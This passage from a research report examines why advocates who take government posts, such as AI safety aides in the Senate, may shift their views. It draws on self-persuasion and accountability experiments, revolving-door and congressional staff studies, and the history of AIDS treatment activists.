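Hooghe could not tell whether long-serving officials had grown keener on Europe or had always been keen, and Geys and colleagues had to guess how many inflexible leaders had already left office. Experiments that assign positions at random avoid both problems. People assigned to argue for a proposal differ only by chance from those assigned to argue against it, so selection cannot explain a disagreement that develops between them afterwards. Such experiments can test one of Lieberman's explanations for the new foremen's change in attitudes, that people find it easier to defend a position if they believe in it.

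### Debaters on an assigned side

University debating tournaments randomly assign who argues for a motion and who argues against it. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) used this random assignment to study debaters at four international competitions. Teams had 15 minutes to prepare, without doing any research, and then debated for about an hour in front of judges. In return for sponsoring the competitions, the researchers could survey debaters just before and just after they spoke. The study covered 473 debaters from 58 countries and 19 motions.

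The surveys measured opinion in three ways. Debaters estimated the probability of a factual statement that would help one side if true. For a motion regretting the European Union's freedom of movement, the statement was that more than 35% of British respondents to a 2018 survey saw more disadvantages than advantages for their country in the open-border area. Debaters also estimated the chance that the side in favour would win most of the other debates on the same motion, which measured their confidence in the case rather than in their own skill. Finally, they divided up to 10 euros between a neutral charity and one connected with the motion. More accurate answers to the first two questions improved debaters' chances of a cash prize, which gave them a reason to answer honestly.

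At the start of the tournaments, debaters on the two sides held the same factual beliefs. After 15 minutes of preparation, those about to argue for a motion rated the factual claims that helped it as 7.2 percentage points more likely to be true than their opponents did. The table shows the gaps between the sides before and after the debate.

| Measure | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
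| Belief in facts that help the motion | 7.2 points | 5.1 points |
| Confidence in the side in favour (online tournaments) | 6.9 points | 7.9 points |
| Donation, on a nine-step scale | 0.10 steps | 0.20 steps |

Across all four tournaments, the gap in confidence before the debate was 5.9 points. The gaps in belief and confidence were each about a quarter of a standard deviation. The donation gap was tiny, and the one measured before the debate could easily have been due to chance. Preparing a case changed what debaters thought was true, and who they thought would win, much more than which cause they would give money to. However, the donation question came last and was the most complicated, and online debaters may have rushed it.

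Hearing the other side for an hour did not reliably bring the two sides closer. None of the changes between the surveys was statistically significant, although the study could have missed a modest narrowing. The online debaters had been listening, since they could think of 2.8 arguments for the opposing side before the debate and 3.5 after it. Differences due to the debaters' own left-wing or right-wing politics did shrink, from 4.6 points to 1.4 on the factual questions. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that disagreement lasts when people have to keep defending their positions, and many debaters had been arguing against their own politics. On the second day of the online tournaments, after at least one unrelated debate, the gap in factual beliefs was still 80% of its size just after the original debate.

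Debaters' beliefs and confidence shifted partly because they thought of almost one more argument for their own side than for the other and did not correct for having searched harder on that side. The researchers estimate that this accounts for 14% of the shift in factual beliefs and 44% of the shift in confidence. Raising the prize for accuracy from 5 euros to 50 had no clear effect. More experienced debaters showed less than half the gap in factual beliefs but just as large a gap in confidence. The judges, most of them experienced debaters, predicted the shift and overestimated it for factual beliefs, so knowing about the bias does not seem enough to prevent it.

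### Later tests of self-persuasion

Brunetti, Cameron and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (AER 2022)*, re-analysed the same data with different statistical methods, and all the main findings held. They also compared the debaters' views with the answers they had given at the start of the tournament. Those arguing for a motion had moved 9.3 points toward it. Those arguing against had also moved toward it, by 1.5 points, though that could be chance. The original team had used the judges' opinions as the neutral point and concluded that both sides moved equally toward the position they argued. Which comparison is right matters for an aide, because she may spend more of her week defending her senator's bills than attacking other people's.

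The effects at the tournaments were about a fifth as large as the average in earlier laboratory studies. The laboratory average is probably inflated, because many of those studies were small and journals prefer striking results.

Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, ran a much larger laboratory test, with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories. Students spent up to five minutes writing against their own opinion, for example in favour of higher tuition fees. Afterwards they were more favourable to the position than students who had written on a neutral topic. Cognitive dissonance theory holds that people who act against their opinions feel discomfort and relieve it by changing the opinion, unless they can tell themselves that they had no choice. The researchers therefore reminded some students that they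 were free to refuse and simply told others to begin. The reminder made students feel freer but had no significant effect on their attitudes. An aide who tells herself that she writes a memo only because it is her job may therefore still move towards the position she argues for.

In the newest experiment, it also mattered when people learned which side they would argue. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, asked Americans in an online sample how likely they would be to vote for ballot propositions. Participants read four pieces of information about a proposition and wrote an argument for a randomly chosen side. When they learned their side only after reading, those who argued for the proposition ended up 7.1 points more favourable than those who argued against it. When they learned it first, the gap was 11.8 points. The information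 was the same, so people who already knew their side must have read it differently. About half of the extra gap appeared while they were reading.

In a companion experiment, Little and Nunnari told participants which party's politicians supported a proposition, either before or after the other information. The order made no difference. They conclude that arguing may bias people more than partisanship does, and suspect that political professionals, who argue for a living, are more prone to this bias than voters. Senate aides, for instance, usually know their senator's position before they read the material on an issue.

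These shifts can outlast the exercise. In *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity*, Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025) had 203 students defend either their own view or the opposite one on divisive issues such as abortion law, some in online debates and some only in writing. To win, students had to make the better argument and convince judges that they sincerely held the view. Students who wrote for the opposite side moved toward it by 0.91 standard deviations, and a smaller shift was still detectable two to six weeks later, though the writing groups included only 52 people. Winning made no difference to how far students moved.

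People who write for someone else may change their own views less if they imagine being that person. In a study summarized by the Institute for Public Relations, people who imagined being someone with the opposing view before coming up with arguments for it shifted less than people who only came up with the arguments. An aide who asks what the senator would say may likewise keep more distance than one who asks what can be said for the bill. The students in Gamba's experiment shifted even though they had to pass as believers, but the experiment had no group that argued the opposing side without pretending, so it does not show whether pretending limited the shift.

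People may also fail to notice that they have changed. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, secretly altered some of the participants' answers on political issues to the opposite position. Participants could come to believe they had held the altered view and make up reasons for it, and the change could last. An insider's memory of her views before she took the job is therefore weak evidence of what they were, and a dated answer from that time is much better.

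### Answering to an audience

An aide also has to answer to somebody for what she writes. The psychologist Philip Tetlock has studied the effects of accountability since the 1980s. He told Julie Beck of *The Atlantic* that it is a matter of "who must answer to whom for what", and that it nearly always influences decisions but does not always improve them. According to Psych Safety's *Accountability*, a summary of his 1985 article, he starts from the assumption that people generally want to keep the approval of those they answer to.

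In a 1989 experiment, Tetlock, Linda Skitka and Richard Boettger asked people what they thought about contested political issues. Some expected to justify their opinions to a liberal, some to a conservative, some to a person whose views they did not know, and some to nobody. Participants who knew the audience's views and had not yet committed themselves shifted toward those views. Those who expected an audience with unknown views thought in more complex ways, weighing both sides and anticipating objections. Participants who had to justify a position they had already stated spent their effort defending it, and their thinking became more rigid.

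Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the research that followed. They concluded that accountability encourages careful, self-critical thought only under particular conditions. Before they form an opinion, people have to learn that they will be accountable for it. The audience should be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and not reveal its own view. It should also care about accuracy and about how people reached their judgment.

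Few aides work under those conditions. Everybody in a Senate office knows what the senator thinks, and the senator has often said it in public by the time a memo circulates. An aide also knows the views of another audience, her old friends from the movement. The experiments do not show whether people who lean toward an audience's view change their private opinion, because people who know an audience will hear their answer may only be showing tact.

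Most of this research used students, but the experiment in *Do the Right Thing* used account, research and creative staff from several advertising agencies, who took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability sometimes led them to emphasize information that was acceptable to the people they felt they answered to, rather than the most accurate information. Professionals may feel more pressure to conform at work than in a laboratory, because they have known their audience for years.

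### Judging the reasoning or the result

An employer can hold people accountable for how they reached a judgment (process accountability) or for whether it proved right (outcome accountability). Process accountability mostly worked better in older laboratory studies. People who expected to be judged on their results tended to stick with failing investments and think less carefully, perhaps because of the pressure. But most of those studies lasted a single session and used tasks whose answers the experimenters already knew.

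Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, compared process and outcome accountability over ten months of a forecasting tournament run for the American intelligence agencies. They randomly assigned 1,850 people to process, outcome or mixed accountability and asked them up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a given date. Everyone received the same forecasting training. The process group was scored on habits that had been associated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often, and on how useful other forecasters found their written reasoning. The outcome group was scored only on accuracy.

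Chang and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in a forecaster's probabilities and runs from 0 (perfect) to 2. Someone who gives an event a 75% chance and is right scores 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125. When the researchers averaged each group's forecasts, the outcome group scored 0.277, the mixed group 0.297 and the process group 0.330. The outcome group's lead grew during the season, probably because its members could drop methods that were not working. Among individual forecasters the difference was smaller, and it disappeared on one of the two accuracy measures.

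Process accountability helped people learn from one another. Readers changed their forecast after 10.6% of the explanations they saw from the process group, compared with 8.2% from the outcome group. About 85% of these changes improved the forecast, whichever group the explanation came from. The mixed group persuaded others nearly as well as the process group did, and its members individually forecast about as well as those in the outcome group.

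Whether this applies to political strategy depends on the question. The forecasters learned the answer to about three questions a month. An aide can get similar feedback by predicting whether a committee will vote on a reporting rule by June. But it may take ten years to find out whether the rule made a moratorium more or less likely, and even then chance and other people's decisions will have affected the outcome. Judging her by results also gives her a reason to prefer bills that will pass easily, whereas a forecaster cannot improve his score by changing events. Someone judging an aide's long-term strategy therefore has little to go on except her reasoning.

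### An aide who writes in a senator's voice

Little and Nunnari's result comes closest to measuring a strategic view, because they asked whether people would vote for a proposal. The 11.8-point gap they found between the two sides is about 1.2 points on a scale from 0 to 10. If both sides moved equally, writing one argument moved each by about 0.6 points, nearly as much as the 0.67-point change in office in the invented example at the start of this report.

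No experiment shows that these effects add up over several hundred memos. They may level off after the first few, or fade as a writer grows used to the work. Experienced debaters showed a smaller gap on the facts, but they change sides from one round to the next. An aide who writes for the same senator every week may not get the same practice in seeing both sides.

The experiments also differ from a career in other ways. Most lasted minutes or hours, and the participants were mainly students or members of online samples. Little and Nunnari chose propositions without a strong partisan side, on which many people probably had no settled opinion. Someone who has spent years worrying about AI catastrophe probably has firmer views, which may change less. But debaters risk only a lost round and a small prize, while an aide's next job may depend on how convincingly she makes the senator's case, which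 could make her views change more.

Debaters also know that their side came from a lottery, so being on it is no evidence of its merits. An aide, however, may reasonably take her senator's support as a sign that a bill is good. Many aides also choose a senator they already agree with, in which case writing for the senator would strengthen the beliefs they arrived with. *Polarized Speech* (Kish 2022), a university news article, quotes Schwardmann as calling the debating study a window into how a politician's beliefs may evolve. The study isolates one cause from the others that operate in a real office.

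The same cause operates outside government. A campaigner who drafts speeches for a moratorium also knows her conclusion before she reads the evidence, and she answers to donors and members whose views she knows well. If arguing affects her as it affected the debaters, she will grow more confident in the moratorium while the aide grows more confident in the reporting rule, and a friendly debate between them is unlikely to reverse this.

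## Data on congressional staff and the revolving door

Laboratory experiments can assign people a side to argue, but they can't reproduce worries about a next job. An aide who writes for a senator knows she will need a new employer when the senator retires or loses. Political scientists and economists have studied the revolving door, the movement of people between government posts and organizations with an interest in policy, mostly through records of jobs, salaries and lobbying fees. These records don't show what people believed, and the few surveys of congressional staff fill only a little of that gap.

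### Work, pay and turnover in a congressional office

A member of the House of Representatives may employ up to 18 full-time staff. The chief of staff runs the office and advises on politics, and the legislative director plans the member's bills and supervises the legislative assistants, who each cover a set of issues. Members don't have time to check most of the assistants' work. *The Effects of Congressional Staff Networks in the U.S. House of Representatives* (Montgomery and Nyhan 2017) reproduces a job description in which a legislative assistant drafts bills, finds other members to support them, works with committees and interest groups, briefs the member before votes and writes speeches.

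Congressional staff are paid little for the responsibility they carry. In 1995 the Congressional Management Foundation, a nonprofit that advises congressional offices, wrote that staff worked long, unpredictable hours for less than they could earn in business or the executive branch, with almost no job security. Montgomery and Nyhan report that salaries, adjusted for inflation, had since fallen further. They expect such conditions to deter people without strong partisan views, which is a form of selection. They also cite research finding that commitment to the party was a better predictor of whether staff left Capitol Hill than commitment to the individual member.

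Most staff who leave a House member's office leave the House altogether. Montgomery and Nyhan examined employment records for almost 13,000 people who held senior or policy posts with House members. Only 12% had held such posts with two or more members, though 44% of those who had served for five or more two-year Congresses had done so. Fewer than 50 people had worked for members of both parties. A House member can dismiss a staffer but usually cannot offer her a career, so she has good reason to care about her reputation with her next employer, who for most House staff will be outside the House.

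Senior staff stay longer. Those who answered a 2016 survey reported in *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes 2018) had spent an average of about five years with their member and nine in Congress. But these averages exclude staff who left before becoming senior, and a fellow on a one-year or two-year placement sees much less of the institution than these senior staff did.

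### What clients pay former staffers for

Many former staffers become lobbyists. *Revolving door lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) examines whether clients pay them for the knowledge they gained in government or for their access to politicians. It looks at what happened to lobbyists who had worked for a senator when that senator left the Senate, because they then lost a contact but still knew as much about policy as before.

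Lobbyists' revenue fell by 24% when the senator they had worked for left office. The fall was immediate and lasting, and it was larger if the senator had been senior or had sat on powerful committees. According to an extract from the paper in Marginal Revolution's *The Value of Political Connections* (2010), revenue also fell after a small group of unexpected departures, which are less likely than planned retirements to coincide with other changes in a lobbyist's business. In a column on the same research, Blanes i Vidal and colleagues put the loss at about $177,000 a year. The figure measures what clients paid for a lobbyist's services, not her salary.

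About three-quarters of the revenue remained after the senator left. Some of it presumably paid for knowledge, and some for contacts the lobbyist still had, such as former colleagues who had moved to other offices. A cruder comparison also suggests that a named connection brings in money. Between 1998 and 2012, the median former official who listed a specific congressional office in lobbying disclosures brought in $87,680 more than the median one who listed none, according to the Sunlight Foundation's *Whose former staffers make the most as lobbyists* (2014). But people who had worked for well-known senators may have been more able to begin with. Comparing revenue before and after a senator's exit avoids this problem.

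Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014), in *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know*, studied the whole federal lobbying industry, about 37,000 people between 1999 and 2008. They counted a lobbyist as connected to a politician if she had given money to the politician's campaign. To measure expertise, they divided each lobbyist's fees among the issues she worked on and added up the squares of the shares:

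HHI = Σ (*Vᵢ* / *V*)²,

where *Vᵢ* is the value of her work on issue *i* and *V* is the value of all her work. Someone who works on a single issue scores 1, and someone who divides her fees evenly among three issues scores 0.33. The average was 0.34.

Bertrand and colleagues found that when a politician moved to a different committee, lobbyists who knew the politician tended to follow. A lobbyist connected to a legislator who moved from health to defence, for example, became more likely to take on defence work. If lobbyists were mainly experts, they would have kept their subject. The effect for any one pair of lobbyist and legislator is small, about 0.03 new issues in common after adjusting for lasting differences among lobbyists and among legislators.

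Expertise had some value. Politicians were connected mostly to lobbyists from their own party, but the specialists they were connected to were more likely than the generalists to come from the other party. Both experts and well-connected lobbyists earned more than others, though the premium for connections was more consistent. Lobbyists tied to a party earned more when it was in power, but specialists did not earn more when Congress took up their subject, because generalists took on some of the work.

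The two teams' measures of connection do not match well. Only about 40% of the former aides whom Blanes i Vidal and colleagues linked to a politician had also donated to that politician's campaign. When Bertrand and colleagues used past employment instead of donations, they found no significant tendency for lobbyists to work on the issues their politicians handled. Some ties between aides and their old bosses had probably weakened. A connection may also include knowledge, since a former aide knows what her senator's voters care about and which arguments he has already rejected.

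### What staffers do before they leave

A movement has more reason to worry about how the prospect of a lobbying job affects a staffer while she is in government than about how clients value her afterward. *Exit Strategy* (Shepherd and You 2020) compared congressional offices that employed future lobbyists with offices that did not. The first group sponsored more legislation, especially in the staffers' last terms. More of their bills concerned health and commerce, subjects on which lobbyists have many clients, and they gave lobbying firms more access shortly before the staffers left.

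The timing suggests that some staffers were preparing for their next job by showing their skills or building relationships. But a staffer also has the most experience in her last term, which could explain some of the extra bills, and a firm may recruit her because she already handles the subjects its clients care about. The pattern also doesn't show that she changed her mind about health policy. She may have held the same opinions throughout and chosen to act on the ones that lobbying firms would notice.

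In 2007, Congress passed the Honest Leadership and Open Government Act, which barred former staffers who had earned at least 75% of a member's salary from lobbying their old employers for a year. Using records of all congressional staff from 2001 to 2016, Elisa Maria Wirsching found that staffers then began to cluster just below the salary threshold. Those who avoided the restriction were more likely to become lobbyists, and they brought in substantially more revenue when they did. Some staffers were therefore willing to give up a little pay in Congress to protect a larger income later. The data don't cover their politics.

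The prospect of outside work also affects who stays. Egerod (2022), in *The Lure of the Private Sector*, found that United States senators were more likely to leave office when similar former colleagues were prospering as lobbyists, and that this effect was strongest among specialists in legislation. If AI policy staff respond similarly, Congress will tend to lose the people with the most technical knowledge whenever companies or well-funded nonprofits are hiring. These departures would change the average strategic view among insiders only if the experts' views differed from everyone else's.

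Only a minority of officials go on to register as lobbyists, at least in the executive branch. *Foot Out the Door* covers more than 15,000 appointees and senior career officials from the George W. Bush and Obama administrations, and counts 692 who later registered, about 6.5% of those who left. However, some former officials work for lobbying firms without registering. *Shadow Lobbyists* (d'Este, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2023) studied former congressional officials who did this. An earlier version (2020) estimated that a firm's lobbying revenue rose by 10 to 20% when one of them joined, which is hard to reconcile with the rule that only people who spend less than a fifth of their working time on lobbying are exempt from registering.

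### Bank regulators who come and go

*The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) used the online CVs of more than 35,000 current and former American bank regulators to test the common suspicion that officials go easy on an industry in return for jobs in it. More people left regulation when enforcement was intense, whereas such a quid pro quo would lead one to expect more moves to banks when enforcement was light. More people also joined regulation when enforcement was intense, and arrivals increased more than departures.

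They think the pattern fits what they call regulatory schooling better. On this view, working as a regulator teaches skills that banks need, especially when the rules are strict. Schooling also gives regulators some reason to favour complicated rules, because knowing those rules makes them more valuable to banks. It therefore predicts officials who are strict but attached to detail, while the bargain predicts officials who are too soft.

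A movement could easily mistake the second kind of official for the first. Suppose a specialist at a government AI testing institute prefers an elaborate reporting and audit regime to a halt on training. An audit regime creates much more well-paid work than a halt does for people who understand the rules, both in government and at companies. She could have this incentive without owing any company a favour. She could also simply believe that audits work better, and her career would look the same whether the incentive or the belief explained her preference.

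Regulators' tenures have become shorter. Chicago Booth's *How "Revolving Doors" between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight* reports that 88% of those who entered regulation in 1988 were still in it three years later, compared with 64% of those who entered in 2008. If departures were spread evenly over the three years, the annual leaving rate rose from about 4% to 14%. People with more education left sooner. Cochrane (2014), an economist, notes on his blog that about 10% of the people in the sample moved between regulator and industry each year. The true rate may be lower, because the sample is drawn from people who posted a CV on a networking site, and they are probably more mobile than their colleagues.

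Attrition causes more drift when turnover is rapid. In a hypothetical agency, 50 of 100 new staff are impatient with small reforms and 50 are content with them, and the impatient are twice as likely to leave.

| | Low turnover | High turnover |
|---|---|---|
| Leave within three years | 12 | 36 |
| Impatient people who leave | 8 | 24 |
| Impatient people who stay | 42 | 26 |
| Contented people who stay | 46 | 38 |
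| Impatient share of those who stay | 48% | 41% |

With the retention rate of 1988, the office hardly changes. With that of 2008, the impatient share falls by nine percentage points.

### What senior staff think voters want

Insiders often justify a modest demand by saying that voters would not accept a bolder one. Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues tested how accurately senior congressional staff estimate voters' opinions. In August 2016 they wrote to the chief of staff and legislative director, or the nearest equivalent, in every congressional office, and 101 people in 91 offices replied. Each estimated the percentage of people in the member's district or state who supported each of five policies: background checks for gun sales, limits on carbon emissions, repeal of the Affordable Care Act (President Obama's health insurance law), more spending on infrastructure and a higher minimum wage.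 The researchers compared these guesses with estimates of local opinion from large national surveys.

Staffers guessed support poorly on all five issues. On background checks, 91% of them underestimated it. On carbon limits, 78% did, and 72% of the guesses missed the survey estimate by more than its margin of error, about seven points. Every Democratic staffer underestimated support for repealing the health law, and nearly every Republican overestimated it. Staffers for members in closely contested seats guessed no more accurately than those for members in safe seats, except for some Republicans on guns.

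Neither years with the member nor years in Congress were related to how accurately staffers judged public opinion on any of the five issues. The survey therefore gives little support, at least on public opinion, to the claim that insiders differ from the base because they have learned how things are. It did not test what they know about committees, votes or other members, which is where most of their advantage probably lies. So an AI safety organization should give more weight to an insider's estimate of how senators will vote than to her view that the public would never support a moratorium, which a poll can check.

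Staffers who supported a policy estimated public support for it 17 to 36 points higher than staffers who opposed it, depending on the issue. People often use their own opinion as a guide to everyone else's. If insiders do so too, one who came to prefer a reporting rule for her own reasons might also come to think that voters preferred it. She would then sincerely describe a political constraint that was partly her own preference.

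Interest groups also seem to matter. Staffers who said they relied more on business and conservative groups, such as the Chamber of Commerce, than on mass-membership and liberal ones, such as the Sierra Club, misjudged their constituents more. This is a correlation, and the choice of issues may have contributed to it. Most people in nearly every district supported background checks, carbon limits and a higher minimum wage, all of which business or conservative groups opposed. On issues where liberal groups held the unpopular view, staffers who relied more on those groups might have misjudged their constituents more.

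Two experiments within the survey come closer to showing influence. In one, staffers read about letters on a bill, and the number of letters, the position they took and who wrote them varied at random. Of the staffers who read that the writers worked for a large local company, 62% thought the letters very or somewhat representative of constituents' opinions, compared with 34% for letters from ordinary constituents and 29% for letters from members of a nonprofit citizens' group. Each group had only 17 to 36 staffers, but the gap between the company employees and the citizens' group was unlikely to be due to chance. Staff seem to discount an organized movement's letters even though its members are constituents too.

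### The one measure of a changed opinion

The other experiment comes closest in this research to testing whether outsiders change staffers' minds. Few staffers would admit that a donor had influenced them, so the researchers used a list experiment, which hides each person's answer. Each staffer read a list of people, including a business representative and a union representative, and reported only how many had given them a new perspective on a policy in the past year. For half the staffers, chosen at random, the list had a fifth item, a group that had contributed to their member's campaign. Any difference between the two halves' average counts should therefore come from that item.

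Staffers given a list of four items chose 2.84 on average, and those given five chose 3.30. From this difference, Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues conclude that about 45% had changed their opinion on legislation after a group gave money. The standard error is 0.27, so the margin of error is about 53 percentage points and the true share could be anywhere from zero to nearly 100%. The question also asked about a "new perspective" after speaking with a group that had given money. A staffer who learned a useful fact from a donor could truthfully say yes without having changed sides, even if the money had no effect.

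Even a precise estimate would cover only one year and would not show which way opinions moved. A movement's lobbyists hope to give staffers new perspectives, and a donor that agrees with the movement could also do so. The method would still suit an AI safety organization that wanted to know how common an embarrassing belief was among its insiders, such as the belief that the movement's main demand is a mistake. It protects individuals but needs several hundred answers, and the movement probably has fewer insiders than that.

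### Offices that hire each other's staff

Staff may also change the politicians they work for. Using data from 1997 to 2011, Montgomery and Nyhan linked two House members if the same person had held a senior or policy job with both within about six years. They then tested whether linked members were more alike than their party, district, seniority and other characteristics would predict.

Members who had shared senior staff were slightly more alike in legislative effectiveness, a score based on how many bills a member introduces and how far they get. A member's predicted score rose by 0.043 points if the members with whom she had shared senior staff scored one point higher. Scores average about 1, with a standard deviation of about 1.5. Members who had shared senior or policy staff also voted slightly more alike, with a coefficient of 0.028. Links through senior staff alone made no measurable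 difference to how members voted, perhaps because the assistants who handle particular issues do most of the work on votes.

Offices that share senior staff may resemble each other because similar members hire similar people. To check, Montgomery and Nyhan looked at pairs of offices that would later share senior staff but had not yet done so. If staff cause the resemblance, these pairs should not yet show it. The coefficient for effectiveness was 0.027, more than half the main result, but too imprecise to distinguish from either zero or the main result. Montgomery and Nyhan accept that the resemblance probably reflects both hiring and influence. In the lower houses of Arizona, Indiana and New Mexico, legislators who shared personal staff did not consistently vote more alike.

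The numbers are small partly because party and district already explain about 90% of the variation in how members vote. An AI safety fellow probably has more room to influence a member than these coefficients suggest, because few members yet have a fixed position on AI, and an aide can influence which question a senator asks or which clause goes into a bill without affecting any recorded vote. But a placement is unlikely to reverse a senator's views. Members mostly hire staff who already share their views, so an insider is also less likely to have a boss who wants to change hers.

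### Where a movement's insiders go next

Businesses hire most of the people in these studies, and the data sets generally track people leaving government without identifying those who came from advocacy groups. The studies therefore provide little direct evidence about people who entered government because of a cause. The formal model of entry from interest groups predicts that the more moderate advocates will enter government, but the career studies cannot test this because they don't measure people's policy preferences before they entered.

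Their logic still applies, since an insider also has future employers to impress. If she expects to return to the movement, she has a career reason to keep the base's approval and may sound more radical than her work in government would suggest. A company might value her for knowing how a testing rule works and whom to call about it. Another congressional office would look for party loyalty and a record of bills passed, which would give her a reason to favour requests that can pass soon. She could lean in a different direction each time her plans changed, without changing her beliefs.

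For AI safety insiders, the destinations overlap, and one foundation has paid for much of the nonprofit work. An insider who hopes for a grant may therefore have more reason to please that foundation than to please the volunteers, whose views on strategy may be very different from the foundation's. If a sponsoring organization sees its insiders becoming more moderate, it should ask what its own donors reward before attributing the change to the Senate.

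Temporary assignments offer a way to separate career incentives from the other causes of a gap between insiders and their movement. A specialist on loan from a university to a federal office usually has a job to go back to, whereas many fellows must find one. A survey could question both groups before and after their time in government. If the fellows moved toward what their likely employers wanted and the borrowed specialists did not, career incentives would be a good explanation. If both moved equally, learning or socialization would be more likely. The comparison would be imperfect, because people who accept a loan may already have more settled opinions, and a borrowed specialist still has to get along with the university that pays her.

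## AIDS treatment activists inside American drug research

The American AIDS activists of the late 1980s and early 1990s left better evidence of their beliefs than job records can provide, because they published dated demands and explained changes to them. The sociologist Steven Epstein also interviewed the activists, and the scientists and officials they dealt with, for *Impure Science* (1996). The activists he describes sat on federal committees as patient representatives. No agency employed them, so hope of promotion or fear of dismissal explains little of what they did.

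### From protest to committee seats

ACT UP, the AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power, started in New York in March 1987, the same month the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved AZT, the first AIDS drug. AZT was toxic and cost $10,000 a year, and other drugs were years from approval because their makers first had to prove they worked. The movement's slogan was "drugs into bodies". On 11 October 1988, more than a thousand people protested at the FDA's headquarters in Rockville, Maryland, and police arrested about 200 of them.

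The protesters wanted patients to have access to any drug that had passed an early safety trial and should in theory work. They wanted the FDA to declare trials unethical if some patients unknowingly received a placebo. They also wanted trials to admit women, people of colour and drug injectors, and to let participants take medicine against the infections that kill people with AIDS. Two weeks later a small group met with FDA officials and raised about five of the forty demands.

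Few of the activists had scientific training. Mark Harrington, who was writing scripts for a film company, stayed up one night listing the words he didn't understand, and the list grew into a fifty-page glossary for other members. Iris Long, a pharmaceutical chemist, taught recruits. In San Francisco, Brenda Lein took home a foot-high stack of papers on one drug and read it about ten times before it made sense.

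The activists could soon tell researchers why trials were failing. Patients would not join or would not follow the rules, and some shared their pills with other participants to reduce the risk of getting only placebo. One New York site had screened 150 people with AIDS for trials of a new drug, ddI, and found three who qualified. Government statisticians such as Susan Ellenberg and David Byar had long thought many of the entry rules needlessly strict, and they became the activists' allies.

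The activists next targeted the AIDS Clinical Trials Group (ACTG), the research network that tested most of the drugs with federal money from the institute Anthony Fauci headed. They gatecrashed one of the network's meetings in late 1989, and on 21 May 1990 a thousand people protested at the National Institutes of Health, where police arrested 82. One activist had suggested taking Fauci to dinner beforehand to warn him. After the protest, Fauci opened all the network's meetings and gave each of 22 community representatives a regular seat on a committee.

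Harrington told Epstein that he had felt wistful as early as 1989, after testifying before a government panel. He knew that activists would never again be so sure of being right, because they would now share responsibility for what happened.

### The quarrel over meeting officials

Members of ACT UP New York's Treatment and Data Committee, who were mostly men, now met officials routinely, but the Women's Caucus did not. Its members wanted the government to change its definition of AIDS, which was based largely on the illnesses of gay men. Women with HIV who had other illnesses could not get disability benefits. Officials said they lacked the data to change the definition, a gap that existed partly because trials had excluded women who might become pregnant. To get a single meeting about this, the women occupied an official's office, telephoned constantly and confronted him in front of 5,000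 of his colleagues.

ACT UP's women's group won a national conference on women and HIV from government officials, held in December 1990. As it closed, three of the women ran into members of ACT UP's Treatment and Data Committee in the hotel lobby. The committee members were on their way to a social event with the same officials. Members of the women's group proposed a six-month moratorium on face-to-face meetings with the government. *A National AIDS Treatment Research Agenda* (1989) had listed meeting with officials among ACT UP's activities, and Mark Harrington, a member of the committee, could not understand why anyone would give up a seat that ACT UP had demanded for years.

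The two sides also fought over particular trials, such as ACTG 076, which tested whether giving AZT to pregnant women would protect their babies from infection. Women's Caucus members, most of them white, called the trial unethical and objected that it put fetuses ahead of adult women. Several African American women who were helping to run the study denounced them, and some black and Latino representatives called ACT UP racist.

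In January 1992 the core of the Treatment and Data Committee left ACT UP and formed the Treatment Action Group (TAG), a smaller body with a narrower purpose. David Barr, a lawyer who had been on the committee, found leaving painful, but said that nobody could run a participatory democracy of 900 people for ever. San Francisco's chapter had already split in similar circumstances. A faction of mostly gay white men with HIV left to form ACT UP/Golden Gate because they wanted to concentrate on drugs. Those who stayed, including many of the chapter's women and people of colour, wanted to take on inequality throughout American health care.

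Little of this came from insiders changing their minds. The Treatment and Data Committee wanted better drugs in 1992, as it had in 1988, but its members now had something to lose by refusing to meet officials, and the women had much less to lose.

The insiders also owed some of their access to the activists they were leaving. A review of Sarah Schulman's history of ACT UP, in a Schneps Media newspaper, describes how the maker of AZT served Harrington and his colleague Peter Staley a very nice lunch. Staley admitted the company feared the protest it might otherwise face. Harrington thought this threat was losing its effect. In a speech printed as *Former ACT UP/NY Scientific Wunderkind Denounces Movement As "Messianic Utopianism"*, he said the press and the drug companies had grown bored with demonstrations.

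### Placebos, blood tests and accelerated approval

The insiders' views on how to test drugs had begun to change by the time they left. Byar argued that a placebo was sometimes the quickest way to get a useful answer. If the FDA instead compared patients on a new drug with similar patients from earlier years, a useless drug might look effective, because people with AIDS were living longer as their general care improved. In 1991 Jim Eigo, who helped write the handbook for the 1988 protest, said he had once seen no need for placebos but now accepted them in short trials of important questions.

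Views on early access took longer to change. From 1989, makers of some unapproved drugs gave them to patients outside trials, and about 16,000 people received ddI this way. Activists still wanted formal approval, because companies could then sell the drugs and insurers would pay for them. Approval was slow because a trial had to run until enough patients had fallen ill or died to show a difference between the groups.

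Activists proposed using a surrogate marker, a laboratory measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about. The obvious candidate was the count of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys. Ellenberg saw that although a low count predicts illness, a drug that raises the count may not keep patients well. The drug might raise it too little or too briefly, or do harm in some other way.

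In April 1992 the FDA formalized a policy called accelerated approval. The agency could approve a drug for a life-threatening disease if the drug's effect on a surrogate marker suggested that a benefit was reasonably likely, and the company had to promise further trials once the drug was on sale. In principle, the agency could withdraw the drug if those trials failed. Martin Delaney, who ran the San Francisco group Project Inform, had campaigned hard for the idea. New York's activists were less enthusiastic. Barr had warned in 1991 that activists would lose the ability to collect data if the government carried out the policy badly.

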